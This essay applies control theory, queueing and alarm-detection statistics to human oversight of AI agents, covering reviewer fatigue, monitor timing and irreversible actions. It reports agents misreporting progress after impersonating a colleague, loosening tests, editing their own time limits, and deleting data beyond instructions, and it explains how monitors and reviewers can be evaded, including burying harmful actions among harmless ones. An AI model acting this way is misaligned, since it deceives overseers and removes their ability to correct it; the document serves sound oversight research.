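In Leong and Doyle's model of stick balancing, where the balancer looks can matter more than the delay. A balancer who watches the midpoint with no delay amplifies errors at least 5.8 times, while the minimum is 4.8 for one who watches the tip half a second late. Shortening the stick also does less harm than a poor viewpoint, since the minimum for a half-metre stick watched at the tip is only 3.8. They suggest that readers try this with an extendable pointer and a cap whose brim hides the pointer's upper part. They report no measurements of their own and describe the model as grossly oversimplified.

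If the gaze drops all the way to the hand, the factor becomes infinite. The tilt of a light stick doesn't affect how the hand moves, so the hand's position carries no information about the tilt, and the system fails Kalman's observability test. That test only shows whether a system is observable, while q measures how control deteriorates as the viewpoint approaches one that gives no information about the tilt.

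Nobody seems to have calculated a q for an AI agent, but some measurements of an agent can stay constant while its behaviour or its work changes. If a coding agent breaks a function and loosens the test for it, for example, the pass rate stays the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its status messages gave no hint of the renamed account, so reading them promptly would not have revealed it.

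### How many bits an overseer needs

The data-rate theorem, which Nair and Evans and also Tatikonda and Mitter proved in general forms in 2004, gives the minimum rate of information needed to keep a growing error under control. If the error grows by a factor a in each step, the overseer needs at least log₂ a bits per step. The requirements for several independent growing errors add up. For the coding agents this comes to one bit every 20 minutes, so an overseer may not need to read all their logs, which people often object is impossible.

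Suppose the overseer knows only that the number of faulty functions lies somewhere in a range 100 wide, and that this range doubles every twenty minutes. After twenty minutes it is 200 wide, and one yes-or-no answer about whether the number is in the upper half brings it back to 100. If answers come less often than once every twenty minutes, the range keeps widening and the overseer's estimate becomes too imprecise to guide a correction.

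Unpredictable disturbances raise the requirement only slightly. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that the number of different messages a report must be able to carry is the whole-number part of a, plus one. If reports come every 20 minutes, a is exactly 2 and each report needs three possible messages. If they come every 19 minutes, a is just below 2, so two possible messages (one bit) are enough.

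One bit every 19 minutes is enough to keep the error bounded, though not small. If up to 10 unexpected faults can appear between reports, the error stays within about 290 functions by the formula in Kostina and colleagues. With two bits per report, the limit falls to about 19 functions. More bits would reduce it only slightly, because the error can't go below the 10 faults that nobody could foresee.

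Kostina and colleagues also prove that a constant delay leaves the minimum number of messages unchanged. But by the time the correction arrives, an error that the overseer had confined to a certain range at the time of the report has grown by a factor of e^(pτ), and new disturbances have added to it. Missing reports are less serious. With a one-bit report every 10 minutes, nearly half can fail to arrive, provided the gaps are spread fairly evenly.

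More information can't make up for lateness even when errors don't grow by themselves. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, study an error that changes only when something disturbs it. Measured in units of the largest disturbance per step, the worst error is at least

T + 1/(2^R − 1)

where T is the delay in steps and R the number of bits per step. With a delay of ten steps, going from one bit to five lowers this from 11 to about 10.03. Halving the delay at one bit lowers it to 6. The researchers compared the formula with the performance of four people who used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. When the researchers both delayed the display and made the steering coarser, the errors from the two changes roughly added up, as the formula predicts.

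Nakahira and colleagues suggest that nerves reflect this trade-off. The nerve that carries head movements from the inner ear has about 20,000 fairly thick fibres, and the eyes compensate for a head movement within about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million thinner fibres, and the eyes take about 100 milliseconds to respond to its signals. The inner ear's fast signals handle unpredictable jolts, while the more detailed visual signals handle things that can be seen in advance. An overseer could similarly use a quick, crude alarm for surprises and a slower, fuller review for plans.

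A single log line can hold hundreds of bits, so the volume of logs rarely limits an overseer. But the theorem assumes that whoever writes the report knows the size of the error and sends exactly the bit the overseer needs. In the proof by Kostina and colleagues, that bit usually indicates whether the error is above or below zero. A log of an agent's tool calls contains no such bit until someone reads it and judges which calls were mistakes.

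The failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined suggest that this judgement is scarcer than the evidence it needs. In 95 failures of multi-agent systems, the fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it, and longer logs would not have helped. A language model annotated the runs, and nobody has yet checked its work against human annotators. The sample also leaves out successful runs, in which agents may have used such evidence.

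The theorem also assumes that the growth is linear and its rate known, that the channel has no errors, and that the overseer can make corrections of any size. When the channel is noisy, an average rate is no longer enough. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each growing quantity then needs its own stream of messages, delivered reliably enough to keep pace with its growth.

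### What an agent's records reveal

A language model on its own is easy to observe. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text in its context window. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) treat that text as the model's state, so anyone who sees all of it knows the whole state. An observer who missed the opening prompt can still recover the state once the model has written enough to push the prompt out of the window.

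Reconstruction breaks down when part of the text is permanently hidden, as with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's text. Liu and colleagues gave two models 100 different hidden prompts, each one token long, and compared 100 tokens of output. The largest group of prompts that produced identical text made up 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. Both models are small and old, and real system prompts are much longer, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Liu and colleagues also constructed a hidden prompt, made of numbers instead of words, that changed LLaMA-2-7B's answer to a question only after the first sentence. A reader who saw only that sentence could not have detected the prompt, which then led the model to add a link to a suspicious website.

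Even full access to the text has limits. It fixes the model's internal activity only for someone who can run the same model, and that person still has to work out what the activity means. An agent's state also extends beyond the text, to its harness and environment. As a rough guide, the parts that matter most to an overseer leave the following traces:

| Part of the state | In the final output | In tool and system logs | In written reasoning |
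|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in use | Only if the result looks odd | Partly, through the choice of actions | Often, if the agent states it |
| Permissions | No | When the agent uses one or meets a refusal | Rarely |
| Pending actions | No | The command that set them up | Sometimes, as part of a plan |
| Subagents (helpers the agent starts) | Rarely | Launches and messages, if the harness records them | The instructions given, but not what the helper does with them |
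| Memory | Indirectly | Reads and writes, if the harness records them | Only the entries the agent mentions |

Goals are hard to infer from actions because different goals can lead to the same action. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without authorisation. In a network log, the upload would look much like a deliberate leak, but the agent wanted a web address that its browser tool could cite. An agent's written reasoning may reveal such a purpose, if the reasoning is accurate.

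An agent's permissions can change without the change appearing in its output. Bühler notes that an agent on a user's machine typically acts with that user's privileges, which may be far wider than the task needs. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which ran on OpenClaw, could also modify their own configuration. An overseer who relies on the settings from the start of a run may therefore have outdated information about what the agent is permitted to do.

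Pending actions are the clearest case of a gap between records. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes an agent that schedules a job, which later runs on its own and opens a network connection. Until the job runs, the overseer sees no activity on the machine. Application logs contain the prompts, the replies and the tool calls that the agent's software declares. System logs contain the job and the connection, but not the conversation that led to them. *AgentLoupe* finds that even an existing tool that combines both kinds of log can't trace the connection back to the exchange in which the agent scheduled the job.

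Better logging would close some of these gaps. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, says structured logs typically include every model call, tool call and decision branch, as well as memory reads and writes. But a complete record of memory shows only what the agent stored, and Wang and colleagues point out that an intact entry can still be false. *AgentTrace* (2026), which proposes a logging system, argues that conventional security methods give particularly little insight when agents chain tools, use memory or work with other agents.

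Sometimes the output hides which part of the system produced it. Wang and colleagues searched 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26, a content filter had crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the people who had earlier labelled the runs blamed a different agent from the one that had crashed.

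### Where the linear theory stops

The simple form of Kalman's test applies only to linear systems. Mathematicians have extended it to nonlinear systems that change smoothly, but Liu and colleagues note that language models don't meet the smoothness condition. For a system that moves between separate states, the only general method is to search for pairs of states that produce the same outputs, and an agent with a file system has far too many states to search.

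Nonlinearity can also help the overseer. In a linear system, known commands never change what is observable, because the overseer can subtract their effect. A language model is nonlinear, so one question may expose a hidden prompt that another would not. When Liu and colleagues optimised the user's prompt to tell hidden prompts apart, the largest group of hidden prompts that GPT-2's output couldn't distinguish shrank to 1% of the total. Well-chosen questions or test tasks may therefore reveal things about an agent that passively reading its logs never would.

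The figure of one bit per doubling time doesn't carry over either. In a linear system, the same data rate is enough to bring an error back to zero, to keep it within limits or to recover from an error of any size. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that these become fundamentally different problems when the system is nonlinear. Keeping an agent within its permissions may need much more or much less information than keeping it on a particular course.

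Some corrections work without any estimate of the error. Restoring the code from a clean copy removes 10 faulty functions as easily as 1,000, so the earlier argument about two indistinguishable situations doesn't apply to it. But the clean copy has to replace whatever is causing the faults. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 others the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and the restored agent would have repeated it.

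For corrections that depend on what the overseer sees, the argument holds for any system, linear or not. The overseer will treat two agents with identical records the same way until those records differ. If the first difference is the harmful action itself, faster review can help undo the harm but cannot prevent it.

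## Why human review slows down as agents speed up

The 29-minute critical delay for the coding agents is calculated on the assumption that every correction takes equally long to arrive. When people review the agents' requests, the correction delay depends on how much the agents send them. Faster agents send more requests to the same reviewers, so each request waits longer, and faults spread faster during the wait.

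### A reviewer's queue

Suppose one person reviews the agents' requests in the order they arrive. On average λ requests arrive per hour, at random moments, and a reviewer who always had work to do would complete μ per hour. The average time from a request's arrival to the decision is then

1/(μ − λ) hours

This includes both the wait and the review. The table shows the result for a reviewer who can complete 12 reviews an hour, or one every 5 minutes. The last column applies the earlier limit for faults that double every 20 minutes, and treats the time to a decision as the whole delay.

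| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a decision (minutes) | Shortest possible halving time of the faults (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 | 11 |
| 8 | 67% | 15 | 22 |
| 9 | 75% | 20 | 45 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 | none |
| 11 | 92% | 60 | none |

The delay rises steeply because a reviewer can't use idle time to work on requests that haven't arrived yet. When requests bunch together, a backlog forms, and the reviewer needs spare time to clear it. At 11 requests an hour, the reviewer has about 5 minutes to spare in each hour, so even a small backlog lasts a long time. At 12 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

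The coding agents exceed their critical delay at about 9.9 requests an hour, when the reviewer still has a sixth of the hour free. If the agents need another 10 minutes to carry out each correction, they exceed it at about 8.8 requests an hour. Decision times also vary widely around the average, and even at 6 requests an hour, about one decision in 18 takes longer than 29 minutes.

Suppose the agents start at 6 requests an hour and then speed up so that both requests and faults come 1.5 times as quickly. Requests rise to 9 an hour, which doubles the delay from 10 minutes to 20, while the critical delay falls from 29 minutes to 19. The loop had plenty of margin before, but the delay now exceeds the critical delay. No strength of proportional correction can stabilise the loop, even though the reviewer is still idle for a quarter of the time.

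### What the formula leaves out

The simple formula assumes a particular spread of review times, in which most are short and a few are long. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a classical result that allows any spread. The average wait before a review begins is

λ/(μ − λ) × (1 + c²)/2 × 1/μ

where c is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. The simple formula corresponds to c = 1. If every review took exactly 5 minutes, c would be zero, and at 10 requests an hour the mean time to a decision would be 17.5 minutes instead of 30. If c were 2, it would be over an hour. Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI to push c upwards, because reviewers can pass most drafts quickly while a few come back later as long repairs. The average task may then take less human time even as the queue gets longer.

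Requests that arrive in bursts lengthen the wait further. Reviewers can shorten it by sharing a queue. When two reviewers share a queue that receives 20 requests an hour, a request gets a decision in about 16 minutes on average, compared with 30 minutes when each reviewer has a separate queue receiving 10 an hour. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't grow without limit, because waiting agents send no new requests.

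*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, uses the multi-reviewer version of the formula. It treats review as too slow whenever the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone can still easily undo the action. It also points out that designers determine the number of requests when they decide which actions need a person's approval. They therefore need to know how many reviewers there will be to choose those actions sensibly.

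### Skimming instead of waiting

Reviewers can also check less, an option the queue model leaves out. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this is the rational response to congestion, since every extra minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In their model, a busy reviewer lets more low- and medium-risk drafts through unread and spends less time on the risky ones.

Skimming can increase delays if missed errors return to the same reviewer. If the reviewer with 11 requests an hour halves the time per review to 2.5 minutes, the mean time to a decision falls from an hour to under 5 minutes. But if one request in ten comes back as a half-hour repair, the average request takes 5.5 minutes. Eleven of them take more than an hour, so the backlog keeps growing.

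People can also start checking less carefully without deciding to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. In August 2026 the company made auto mode, in which an automated classifier screens the agent's commands, the default on most of its Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands were probably safe.

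A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the software vendor Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's results, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was arguing for its own new default, but the gap is very large. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since the testers missed more than four fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

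Approval prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

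People also admit to not reading permission prompts. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving. The same caution applies to Anthropic's interpretation that experienced users approve actions automatically as a deliberate strategy, although those users also interrupted more often.

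Sending more actions to a human reviewer can make oversight worse if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An automated guard scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After 25 reviews, the chance of catching one drops by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. When the guard sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions.

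An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying a harmful action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard sent most routine actions to the reviewer, a harmful action hidden among 50 harmless ones was approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent about a quarter of them, the attack never worked at that volume. Turan says these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The human testers in Anthropic's comparison started far below the simulated reviewer's perfect score.

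### Out of touch when it matters

Automation, as well as tiredness, can make supervisors respond badly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more a system does by itself, the less skill and knowledge of the situation its operator keeps, so the operator is least prepared just when the system needs help. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris called the same difficulty the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". It involves a loss of situation awareness, the perception and understanding of relevant conditions, when people stop taking part in the work and only receive information about it.

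Reviewers who haven't followed an agent's work must reconstruct what happened before they can judge it, which lengthens the judgement part of the delay in the oversight loop. Those who have followed it can often decide at once. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* compared reading an agent's code to reading another person's handwriting. Developers also had to review the whole result again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts.

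More reliable agents can make this problem worse. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people become complacent when an agent is nearly always right. They write that a supervisor needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. A pause button provides only part of that control, because the user still has to know when to press it.

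*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents that delegate to one another leave the operator less time between a failure and its consequences, while also giving the operator more to supervise. The paper reviews 240 documented testing practices but does not establish whether operators can cope, which it leaves to future research with human subjects.

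### What developers do while an agent works

For the interview study, researchers spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Most never went out of their way to look at an agent's reasoning while it worked. They had usually given it small tasks that it finished quickly, so they waited for the result. When they noticed a problem midway, redirecting the agent often failed. One developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, which adds to the time before a correction takes effect.

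After a run, the developers relied on shortcuts. They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, and one had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. But another developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

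Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined what happens when passing tests are misleading. Each of 36 participants, all with at least basic knowledge of Python, completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

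Of the tasks with silent defects, 71 produced usable results. Participants fixed the defect in 28 and handed over faulty code in 43. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required check, but in 23 of these the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. One task asked for code to total a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed the error, but testing a cancelled charge would have missed it. In five tasks, participants failed to recognise the defect even though the output they produced showed it.

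Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped them catch the other defects, because they spent some of the extra minutes on repairs. If reviews took this long, a quick reviewer could do about 10 an hour and a careful one between 5 and 6. With 5 requests an hour, the quick reviewer would reach a decision in about 11 minutes on average, including time in the queue. The careful reviewer would catch more defects but take about 108 minutes, which is far too long for the coding agents.

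Participants also became more alert after a visible failure, though perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The experiment used short tasks and planted defects, which varied greatly in difficulty. Participants resolved 8% of the hardest defects and 75% of the easiest. Success rose from 17% among beginner programmers to 57% among advanced ones, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

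### Short runs and frequent checks

Many organisations have avoided long unsupervised runs. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed practitioners whose agents were in use or in pilot trials for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Of the 60 systems with an answer, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than 5. In interviews with 20 teams, developers said they limited the steps on purpose, partly because their agents' planning was unpredictable. About two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond without causing problems, so pausing for a person did little harm.

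The survey ran from July to October 2025, and its respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks. Agents have since run for longer in at least some settings. The Copilot agent's median first run, for example, was 35 steps. The figures are therefore better evidence of teams' initial caution than of typical practice at the end of 2026.

Short runs limit how far an error can spread, but they take a lot of human attention. At Copilot's pace of roughly 25 seconds a step, an agent that stops after every ten steps works for about four minutes at a time. If each review takes five minutes, two such agents keep one reviewer busy almost constantly.

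### How much of the lost time people can recover

The case for human review is stronger than these figures suggest, because many of the requests that reach reviewers don't need their attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can't affect anything outside, cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. For the reviewer with 11 requests an hour, the same cut would leave fewer than 2 and reduce the mean time to a decision from an hour to about 6 minutes. The remaining requests are probably harder than average. If they took 15 minutes each, the mean time would be about 27 minutes, still much less than an hour but barely within the coding agents' limit.

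Review time also depends on how well a system chooses which decisions to pass to a person. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each system made 28 decisions an hour, the reviewer in the queue model would take nearly an hour to respond to the first and about 16 minutes to respond to the second.

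Choosing which actions to send for review is difficult when the actions are ambiguous. On Turan's deliberately hard set, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer. Ordinary work contains many more clear cases, so the result doesn't rule out selective review, but it suggests that selective review will save the least time where risk is hardest to judge.

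Reviewing plans instead of steps replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one, which people also seem to take more seriously. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, although a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command. In the interview study, developers said working on the plan beforehand saved them review and repair later.

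But an approved plan doesn't show what the agent does when it meets an obstacle. Passi and Singh recount how the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated research system, ran into a time limit during testing. It tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making its experiment faster. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

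Better interfaces can help reviewers set limits that last beyond a single decision. *Options, Not Clicks* tested one that lets a user approve a class of actions within a boundary, such as sending emails only to addresses at one company. Later requests inside the boundary needed no prompt. Over nine tasks, the 16 participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with a conventional interface. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that connects a request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences, which a person who quickly approves each step separately may never notice.

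An organisation can measure whether such changes work for its own reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the requests and comparing the number reviewers catch under their normal workload with the number they catch when they have enough time. It also recommends tracking how long requests have been waiting and how long reviewers spend on each decision. A short queue alone is a poor sign of success, because reviewers can keep it short by approving everything without reading it. When the load exceeds what the reviewers can handle, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

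## Irreversible actions and the timing of automated alarms

Stability is the wrong test of whether an overseer can prevent irreversible harm, because errors can do lasting damage before they die away. With a total delay of 15 minutes, an overseer can bring the coding agents' faults under control. But if a faulty function deletes customer records five minutes after an agent writes it, reducing later faults won't restore them. Even with a delay of an hour, when no proportional correction can control the faults, the overseer can still cancel a deletion that an agent has scheduled for midnight.

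For an irreversible act, the overseer has to meet a deadline. Counting from the start of the fault, the condition is

detection delay + decision time + intervention time < time to the point of no return

The detection delay ends at the first alarm. Decision time runs from the alarm to the order to stop, and intervention time runs from the order until the agent stops.

A reviewer can meet the deadline on average and still miss it often. The reviewer who receives 6 requests an hour takes 10 minutes on average to reach a decision. If the agents carry on in the meantime and the deadline is also 10 minutes, 37% of the decisions come too late. The deadline would have to be 30 minutes for 95% of them to be in time.

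Sometimes the first faulty action is irreversible, so an alarm raised after it is too late. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, Gemini 3 Flash received an instruction that began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. The model deleted it all without asking, including the archive it had just made. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts such actions with a chatbot's mistakes, which a user can notice and discard before anything outside the conversation changes. A monitor has to judge an irreversible action while it is still a proposal, from its text or by simulating its consequences, and the harness has to hold the action until the monitor has finished.

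### An inbox in February 2026

An accident with an email agent shows why it helps to separate these times. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, software that runs an AI agent on the user's computer. According to her posts, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the agent's history to fit the model's context window. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

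It is unclear when the deletions started, but by 6:00 pm Yue had noticed enough to ask the agent what it was doing. A screenshot shows that she told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and repeated the order in capitals at 6:03, while it kept running deletion commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

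About a minute passed between her question and her first order to stop. Stopping the agent then took at least a couple of minutes, plus the run to the computer. A faster alarm could have saved only the emails the agent deleted before she noticed. She lost the rest because she had no stop command that worked from where she was.

Nobody seems to have established why her messages had no effect. In Claude Code and Codex, a message to a working agent arrives only with the next tool result, as Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) explain in *TraceLab*, a study of the logs of 43 developers. About 4% of the tool calls in those logs lasted more than a minute. If OpenClaw works in a similar way, a message telling the agent to stop a command may not reach it until that command has finished.

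The average step in the same logs takes about 28 seconds, so an agent at that pace would take only six or seven steps in three minutes. But one of the commands in Yue's screenshot was meant to trash every email in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. So the number of actions an agent can take during a delay is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

When an action becomes irreversible also depends on where it takes place. Gmail normally keeps messages in its trash for 30 days. If the agent only moved emails there, Yue had a month to recover them, and she lost time but no data because of the slow stop.

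Yue had tried the arrangement on a test inbox for weeks and called the episode a "rookie mistake", Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. She had also removed the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so it could not reveal the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that compaction occurred in 9.7% of sessions in ordinary use, and about 86% of compactions happened mid-task, when the user may not have been watching.

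### Quick alarms and false alarms

A monitoring program can detect trouble sooner than a person, but its designer has to decide how much evidence to require before it raises an alarm. Requiring little evidence will interrupt many healthy runs, but requiring a lot may delay the alarm past the deadline.

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The monitor keeps a running total that rises with each suspicious observation and falls with each normal one, but never drops below zero. When the total reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. A simple version appears in Modgil's *Bistable by Construction* (2026):

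S(now) = max(0, S(before) + e − 0.1)

Here e is 1 if the agent's latest action produced an error and 0 otherwise. Each error therefore adds 0.9 to the total, each other action subtracts 0.1, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1.0.

Suppose one of the coding agents makes a chance error at action 2 and then goes seriously wrong from action 8 onwards:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
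|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | | yes | | | | | | | yes | | yes | yes |
| Total | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The alarm comes at action 9, one action after the fault began. With a threshold of 2.0 it would come at action 11, but the lower threshold is easier to reach by accident. If action 6 had also produced a chance error, the total would have reached 1.5 before the fault began.

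The next table gives averages for this rule when its total starts at zero. Errors are assumed to be independent and to occur in 5% of a healthy agent's actions and 50% of a faulty agent's.

| Threshold | Actions until a false alarm (healthy agent) | Actions until a true alarm (faulty agent) | Faulty agents caught within 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 74 | 4 | 81% |
| 2.0 | 304 | 6 | 50% |
| 3.0 | about 1,280 | 8 | 19% |

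Raising the threshold by one makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds only two actions to the average delay. That trade-off is worthwhile for a fault that does its damage slowly. But if the damage becomes irreversible after five actions, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 reduces the share of faults caught in time from 81% to 50%.

The pattern is general. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves that raising the alarm threshold increases the time to a false alarm at least exponentially but the detection delay only about linearly, provided the designer knows the statistics of normal and faulty behaviour. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes a multi-agent version of such an alarm, which adjusts its threshold during the run to keep false alarms at a chosen rate.

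No other method can avoid the trade-off. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, the worst-case detection delay is at least about

ln γ / D

where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and D is the average evidence that each observation provides once the fault has begun. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is optimal by Lorden's measure. To halve the delay at the same false-alarm rate, an overseer needs observations that are twice as informative.

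Real monitors can fall far short of this limit. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested monitors that scan a language model's output as it appears to detect when the model starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best monitors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Itkin traces much of the gap to the monitor's score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in its input, a loss that adjusting the threshold can't recover.

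False alarms can also do damage if the monitor sends them to the agent as accusations. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents wrongly accused of an error damage correct work. One remedy blocked destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence of a problem or the user confirmed a second time. In tests with two models, this reduced harmful over-correction by about 72%.

### Counting from the first rogue step

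Most tests of monitors ask only whether an alarm sounded at some point in a run. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, also measure when. They had language models generate 9,429 runs by coding agents, based on 127 patterns of incident such as stolen data and deleted databases. In each bad run, annotators confirmed the first rogue step, which is the first action that departs from the authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. This marks the start of the fault, and the point of no return may come at the same step or later. The benchmark has three measures of timing:

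- The Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the alarm comes at the first rogue step or up to three steps after it.
- The Intervention Gap is the average number of steps from the first rogue step to the alarm. It is negative if the alarm tends to come before the agent has done anything wrong.
- Tokens Saved is the share of the text from the first rogue step onwards that a stop at the alarm would prevent from taking effect. It leaves out alarms that came too early.

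Felicia and colleagues compared four monitors on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs of the same tasks. StaticGuard searches for 847 suspicious text patterns. ConstraintGuard applies rules in 23 categories, such as a ban on contacting unapproved websites. LLMJudge uses a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge each step in context. HybridGuard uses the text patterns first and passes uncertain steps to the model.

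| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Early Intervention Rate | Intervention Gap (steps) | Tokens Saved | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | 86% | 0.23 | −5.0 | 79% | 78% |
| ConstraintGuard | 24% | 0.08 | −5.3 | too few cases | 25% |
| LLMJudge | 95% | 0.89 | −0.4 | 91% | 6% |
| HybridGuard | 76% | 0.40 | −2.7 | 88% | 44% |

An alarm at a random step would have an Early Intervention Rate of 0.24, so StaticGuard's timing is no better than chance. It flags most rogue runs because it flags most runs of any kind, and in rogue runs the alarm comes on average five steps before anything goes wrong. Stopping the agent at every alarm would prevent a lot of harm but also stop more than three quarters of the honest work.

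LLMJudge is much better, and its median alarm came at the first rogue step. Because the monitors saw each action before it ran, an alarm at that step could still block it. All of LLMJudge's alarms for destructive actions came within the window, but only 78% of its alarms for data theft did. This is worrying because nobody can recall data that has left the organisation. Each category had only about 18 rogue runs, so these percentages are imprecise.

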